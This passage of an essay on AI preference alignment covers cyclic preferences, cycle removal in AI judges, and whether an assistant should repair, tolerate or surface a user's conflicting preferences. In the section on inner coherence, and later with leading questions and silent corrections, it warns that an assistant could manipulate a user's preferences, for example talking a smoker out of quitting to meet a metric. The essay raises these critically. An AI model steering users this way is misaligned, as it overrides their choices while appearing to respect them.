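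In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) consider Nash learning too pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They suggest starting from one answer and repeatedly moving to another, with a higher chance of moving to answers that people prefer to the current one. Applied to Maya's 80% preferences, with all four jobs equally likely at the start, this process settles on A, B and C about 32% of the time each and on D about 5%.

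They also prove that reward learning is a good approximation when cycles are weak. When they are, the first step of their method, and of a natural algorithm for Nash learning, nearly matches reward learning based on how well each answer does on average. The cyclic part of the preferences affects the result only from the second step. How much the Bradley–Terry assumption matters therefore depends on how strong the cycles in the data are.

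### Are cycles mostly noise?

Some researchers think developers should remove cycles before training. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. Several models compared four answers to each prompt, two at a time. On average, 4.9% of prompts produced a cycle, and the highest rate for any model was 6.7%.

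Slips could easily explain such low rates. If a judge ranks four answers and slips once in its six comparisons, the slip creates a cycle only if the two answers aren't neighbors in the ranking, which is true of three of the six pairs. Slips in about 1.6% of comparisons would therefore produce cycles for 4.9% of prompts. If the judge decided every comparison by tossing a coin, 62.5% of prompts would produce a cycle.

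Liu and colleagues remove the smallest set of preferences that breaks every cycle, as niplav's method does. They then score each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and train a language model on the scores. On Arena-Hard, one model scored 52.7 with this method and 51.4 with raw win rates, and a second model scored 52.3 and 51.8. These differences are modest, and each score is the highest from any point in two training runs, so luck could account for part of them. In another test, breaking cycles at random raised the score from 51.2 to 51.6, while reversing the conflicting preferences instead of removing them lowered it to 51.0.

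Removing cycles can correct only a small share of a judge's errors. With one set of instructions, the main judge picked the right answer in 85.7% of comparisons, and 6.7% of prompts produced cycles. If the errors had been independent of one another, about a third of prompts would have produced cycles. Most of the errors must therefore have been consistent with some ranking, and a method that looks only for cycles would miss them.

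The results also include a surprise for anyone who thinks that cycles are just noise. Liu and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, and the more accurate ones produced more cycles:

| Accuracy | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 85.7% | 6.7% |
| 84.2% | 6.3% |
| 82.0% | 5.7% |
| 76.8% | 2.3% |

The correlation is 0.98, though with only four data points. Ties might explain it, because Liu and colleagues count a tie as a wrong answer, but a tie can't be part of a cycle. Instructions that lead a judge to declare more ties would therefore lower both figures. Or a more careful judge may notice different strengths in different pairs of answers, as Maya does with her jobs.

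The case for removing cycles is strongest when there is a correct answer. If a judge's verdicts on three solutions to a math problem form a cycle, at least one verdict is wrong. People's preferences about jobs or paintings need not have a correct answer, and cycles in preferences aren't always slips. Butler and Pogrebna's students repeated some of their cycles days later, more often than slips would explain.

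Liu and colleagues' method would have to drop one of Maya's preferences, and three are equally good candidates. If it dropped her preference for C over A, the scores would be 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −3 for D. The assistant would then learn to recommend A over C, the opposite of what she said. A Bradley–Terry model would at least have left A and C tied.

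## Should an assistant repair, tolerate or surface a person's conflicts?

Suppose Maya gives an AI assistant her scores and comparisons for four jobs and asks for a shortlist. An assistant that repairs her preferences returns one ranking, perhaps A, B, C, D. An assistant that tolerates the conflict drops D and returns A, B and C in no particular order. An assistant that surfaces the conflict also drops D, but tells her that her preferences among the other three run in a circle. It points out that A beats B on pay and free time but is far behind on interest, and asks her what matters to her.

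Job D ranks last whichever policy the assistant follows. The policies differ in who chooses among the other three, and in how much work they leave to Maya.

### Giving her one ranking

Maya asked for help with a decision, and a single ranking gives her the most help for the least effort. Savage repaired his own preferences and was glad he had, and Armstrong hoped that an AI system could do something similar for people who can't do it themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize utility functions, but they think a single scale is often good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. Asking about every inconsistency would also be exhausting, since most households in Kader's data bought groceries inconsistently and few would want to discuss it.

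Three repaired rankings fit Maya's preferences equally well. If the assistant breaks the tie alphabetically, she reads that A is her best option and can't tell that B and C were equally well supported. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which an AI system steers people who have not yet formed a preference into the careers it was programmed to treat as best.

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) also provides some evidence that people don't resolve inconsistencies by making the smallest possible change. Researchers gave 60 people inconsistent information and a plausible explanation of the inconsistency, then asked what they would keep, discard or alter. Most changed more than they needed to, and in one type of problem over 90% did. They were more willing to give up general rules than particular facts. The study concerned beliefs, so it bears on preferences only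 indirectly. But if Maya realized that she had been counting criteria and ignoring the size of the differences, she might well rethink all her comparisons instead of making the minimal repair of reversing just one.

### Leaving the conflict alone

The best argument for tolerance is that it doesn't attribute to Maya a ranking she doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often have gaps in their preferences. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain.

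Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a decision in three steps: evaluate the options on each value separately, combine the evaluations as far as the person is willing to, and then choose using a ranking that may be incomplete. In Maya's case, the first step produces her table of scores. The second puts D last and may leave A, B and C unranked. An assistant that works this way keeps the reasons they are unranked, which a reward model discards.

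They also propose that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of its role rather than the user's preferences. A good human assistant admits to being unsure what someone wants, and doesn't pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard. Such an assistant also understands that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and may try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt others out of anger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide on these standards collectively. They add that developers already train models toward such standards to some extent, since the people who compare answers usually judge which is more helpful or harmless, rather than which they would want for themselves.

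However, their argument is about gaps, and Maya's preferences form a cycle. They rely on Thornley's and Petersen's replies to the money pump, which don't protect cyclic preferences. To apply their approach to Maya, the assistant has to treat A, B and C as unranked, and so ignore three preferences she stated. That seems to distort her preferences less than inventing a ranking would.

The main objection to tolerance is that Maya asked for help choosing between good jobs and got the same good jobs back. Tolerance works best when the conflict doesn't affect what she has to decide now, such as whether to turn down D today. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wouldn't stop at the shortlist either, because their ideal assistant also helps the person make an informed choice.

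### Helping her become more coherent

Kanwal and Tran are concerned with what happens over months or years of using an AI system, during which a person's preferences change partly because of the system. In their proposal, the system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that respect several limits. One of these, called inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as her short-term wants and her long-term commitments. If Dₜ measures how much the layers disagree at time t, the system must keep

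D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T ≤ ε

Here ε is the amount of conflict allowed, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight.

One proposed measure, D, counts the pairs of options that two layers of a person's preferences rank in opposite orders. Suppose a smoker's urges rank a cigarette first, chewing gum second and a walk third, while her commitment to quitting ranks them in reverse. The layers disagree about all three pairs, so D is 3. If she comes to crave gum more than a cigarette, D falls to 2.

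But D would fall to 0 if she abandoned her commitment and adopted the ranking of her urges. An assistant could therefore satisfy this limit by talking her out of quitting. Two of Kanwal and Tran's other limits are meant to prevent such outcomes. Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, she isn't too dissatisfied with what happened. This offers little protection here, because she would judge by her preferences at that point, and if she had been thoroughly persuaded, she would be satisfied. Bounded influence restricts how far and how fast her preferences can move from a baseline, such as the preferences she would have developed without the system. This would stop the assistant from talking her out of quitting, but it could also stop the assistant from helping her quit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction.

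Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the amount of conflict the system may induce, but the sum in the formula also includes conflict that was already there. If a smoker was torn before she used the assistant, her conflict could exceed the limit whatever the assistant did. The assistant would then be under pressure to end her conflict quickly, in favor of either smoking or quitting. Measuring conflict against a baseline, as they do for influence, would fix this.

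They present the proposal as a sketch and leave the measures and limits open, but one of their examples suggests a good question for Maya. In it, someone pursues a higher income to support a family, but the longer hours undermine that commitment. If Maya wants high pay for the sake of something else, asking what the money is for may help her more than asking whether pay matters more than free time.

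### Do people want to fix their inconsistencies?

Surfacing the conflict lets Maya use knowledge that isn't in her scores. For example, she may know that she has always quit boring jobs within a year. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends this kind of approach for moral questions. It endorses the view that conflicts between values are often real, not errors, and that AI can at best clarify them and leave the person to resolve them. It also cites the worry that an adviser who extrapolates from a person's existing commitments may leave less room for those commitments to develop. This worry applies to both repair and tolerance.

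The paper's prototype, CONSIDER, argues against the user's position on a divisive issue to help the user understand their own values better. The paper describes the prototype's design and risks but doesn't report a trial with users, and it addresses disagreements between people, not within one person. Experiments in economics provide more direct evidence of what people do when they see their own inconsistencies.

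Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, in three stages:

1. Participants saw six rules, including transitivity and independence, illustrated with colored circles. For each one, they decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They also saw reversed rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A".
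2. They made 33 choices between lotteries.
3. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

Any of these decisions could determine what a participant was paid. About 85% accepted each normal rule, and about 10% accepted each reversed one. People who accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it than people who didn't.

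Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study of the independence rule with 500 people. The table shows how participants in both studies responded to violations:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Changed neither | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
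| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. The laboratory results support this, especially for transitivity, although 41 violations is a small number. The online results support it less, because people changed their choices to fit the reversed rule, which makes little sense, as often as to fit the normal one. Some of them may have been going along with whatever rule was on the screen. In the same study, people with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to drop it, while people with above-average scores did both about equally often.

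In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data rule by rule. People revised their choices to fit the normal version of a rule significantly more often than the reversed version for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that Erna breaks when an orange leads her to take the apple, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a new online experiment with 451 people, they confirmed the result for Erna's rule, but the effect was smaller. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

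Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought the original design favored the rules, partly because sensible rules look better next to absurd ones. They left out the reversed rules, called the normal ones "choice assistants", and let all 237 participants in their main analysis revise every decision, whether or not they had broken a rule. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the lotteries are identical except that the first has a slightly better chance of paying €9. But the same random number decides both, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first pays nothing when the second pays €30. Someone who dreads regretting their choice in those cases might reasonably choose the second.

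Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that clearly fit one description, 70% were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, while Herweg and colleagues included people who had rejected it from the start. The second study also made the reasons for breaking the rules easier to see. Maya has clear reasons for each of her preferences, so her situation seems closer to the second study. She may hurry to fix her preferences if the assistant tells her only that they are circular, but she may decide that nothing needs fixing if it also shows her the scores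 behind each one. None of these experiments involved a conversation with an AI assistant or a choice as important as a career.

### The question can decide the answer

The assistant in the example asked Maya about A's low score for interest. That was a fair question, but each preference in her cycle has a weak point, so the assistant could have asked others:

| Question | Preference she might give up | Job that would then come first |
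|---|---|---|
| Could you put up with work as dull as A? | A over B | B |
| Would B leave you enough free time? | B over C | C |
| Does C pay enough? | C over A | A |

Each question is reasonable, and each could lead her to a different job. An assistant that asks only one of them may be choosing for her while appearing to leave the choice to her. A has the largest shortfall, 7 points compared with 4 for each of the others, which is some reason to mention it first, but showing her all three weak points together would be safer.

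Maya's answer may also change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran describe asking about preferences as an intervention, because the wording and order of questions affect the answers. They also cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. People who need help with a conflict often have preferences like that. If Maya is happy with job B a year later, that doesn't show that the assistant's question was fair.

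Hohnen-Ford and colleagues raise a similar concern about chatbots that researchers have designed to moderate people's political views. If someone moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of attitudes to immigration after a short conversation, the change in score doesn't show whether they thought again, were tired, or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let p be the chance that the assistant guesses wrong if it doesn't ask, and q the chance that it gets the wrong answer if it does, for instance because Maya is tired or the wording led her. Let L be the cost to her of acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the question in time and attention. Asking is worthwhile if:

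(p − q) × L > c

If the assistant picks one of the three tied rankings at random and only one is right, its chance of error, p, is 2/3. If a good question reduces that chance to q = 1/3 and the loss from choosing the wrong job, L, is $6,000, asking is worth $2,000 to her, far more than a few minutes of her time. For a sandwich, L is so small that a question is rarely worth asking. If she can easily reverse the choice, L is only what she would lose by switching back. A question so leading that q equals p isn't worth asking, however much is at stake.

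Each additional question also burdens a person more than the last. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, participants left 31% of their first inconsistencies unresolved and 40% of their last, a difference that could be chance. In another version, which charged people $1 to choose for themselves and gave them more inconsistencies to review, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%. An assistant that asks about every small conflict may get careless answers when it asks about an important one.

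### A slip

The woman who misreads a salary chooses A over B, although she prefers B. Her comparisons match Maya's, so repair could return any of three rankings, only one of which is hers. Tolerating the conflict leaves the error in place, so she might still take A. If the assistant shows her the comparison along with both salaries, she can correct it herself. This fits Kanwal and Tran's proposal that AI systems shouldn't increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences and may help reduce them.

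For less serious slips, the assistant can make the likely correction and say so. If someone who always orders decaf in the evening clicks on regular coffee, the assistant can switch the order and tell her, "I've assumed you meant decaf." She can read that and undo the change in a couple of seconds. Making the correction silently would be worse, because she may have wanted regular coffee that evening and would have no chance to say so.

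### A resolution broken at night

Suppose a man tells his assistant in the morning not to order him any alcohol this month, then asks it to order a bottle of wine at eleven that night. Repairing the conflict by counting does badly here, because requests for wine on five nights would outnumber a resolution he stated once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which would favor the morning instruction. But he may have reconsidered during the day, or friends may have arrived.

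In this case, tolerating the conflict favors the request he made in the morning. If the assistant does nothing because his wishes conflict, he gets no wine. Reminding him of his resolution and asking whether he still wants the wine seems better, but he would have to answer when his craving is likely to be strongest.

Developers' published rules address this kind of conflict but don't fully settle it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models directs them to care about users' long-term well-being, not just their immediate interests, and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Under the constitution, a user's reliance on the model is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec requires the assistant to briefly point out when a request may conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and to respect the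 user's decision once the user understands the concern. Under that rule, the assistant would remind the man of his longer-term goal, then give him the wine if he insisted.

The best time for the assistant to ask what to do if he changed his mind at night was in the morning, when he announced his resolution. He might have chosen a reminder, an hour's delay or a flat refusal. The assistant would then be following an instruction he gave, while calm, for exactly this situation. Kanwal and Tran recommend such commitment devices for bringing people's actions into line with their longer-term values. He should still be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps with a day's notice, because a resolution can be a mistake too.

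### A conflict between deep values

The person choosing between democracy with a risk of poverty and security without political freedom hasn't made a mistake. To repair her preferences, the assistant would need an exchange rate between freedom and money. She may not have one, and asking for it might only lead her to make up a number. The calculation about questions doesn't help much either, because it assumes that one of the answers is right. If neither is, the assistant should leave the decision to her because it is her life, not because she is more likely to get the answer right.

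Telling her that her values conflict also helps little, since she is probably already worried about it. An assistant can help more by finding out how likely poverty is if she stays, or what daily life is like for people who moved. It can also look for a third country that offers both freedom and a decent income. By Marino's test, finding such a country would end the conflict without her giving up either value. If there isn't one, the assistant can tolerate the conflict, and she can reasonably remain torn even after she decides.

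### A choice that can't be undone

If Maya accepts one job, she will lose the other offers. When a person's preferences are uncertain or in conflict, Kanwal and Tran want an AI system to prioritize keeping that person's future options open. The assistant could suggest that Maya ask all three employers for another week, and help her turn down only D in the meantime.

Keeping options open is good advice for a week but a doubtful general policy. If C's offer expires on Friday, waiting until Monday means rejecting C. Even if it seemed cautious, an assistant that always favored open options would also tend to steer people away from emigrating or having children, which are among the choices they may value most.

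High stakes justify asking more than once. Butler and Pogrebna's students often changed their answers within days, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a person will want next week. The assistant could ask Maya on two different days, listing the jobs in a different order and mentioning all three weak points each time. If she chooses B both times, she has a much better basis for accepting it. If her answers differ, the assistant should tell her so instead of picking one for her.

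Sometimes the person can't be asked, as when a patient is unconscious and their earlier answers conflict. Doing nothing may be the most harmful option, so some repair is unavoidable. But if two treatments fit the patient's answers about equally well, the doctor can choose the one that leaves more for the patient to decide after waking up.
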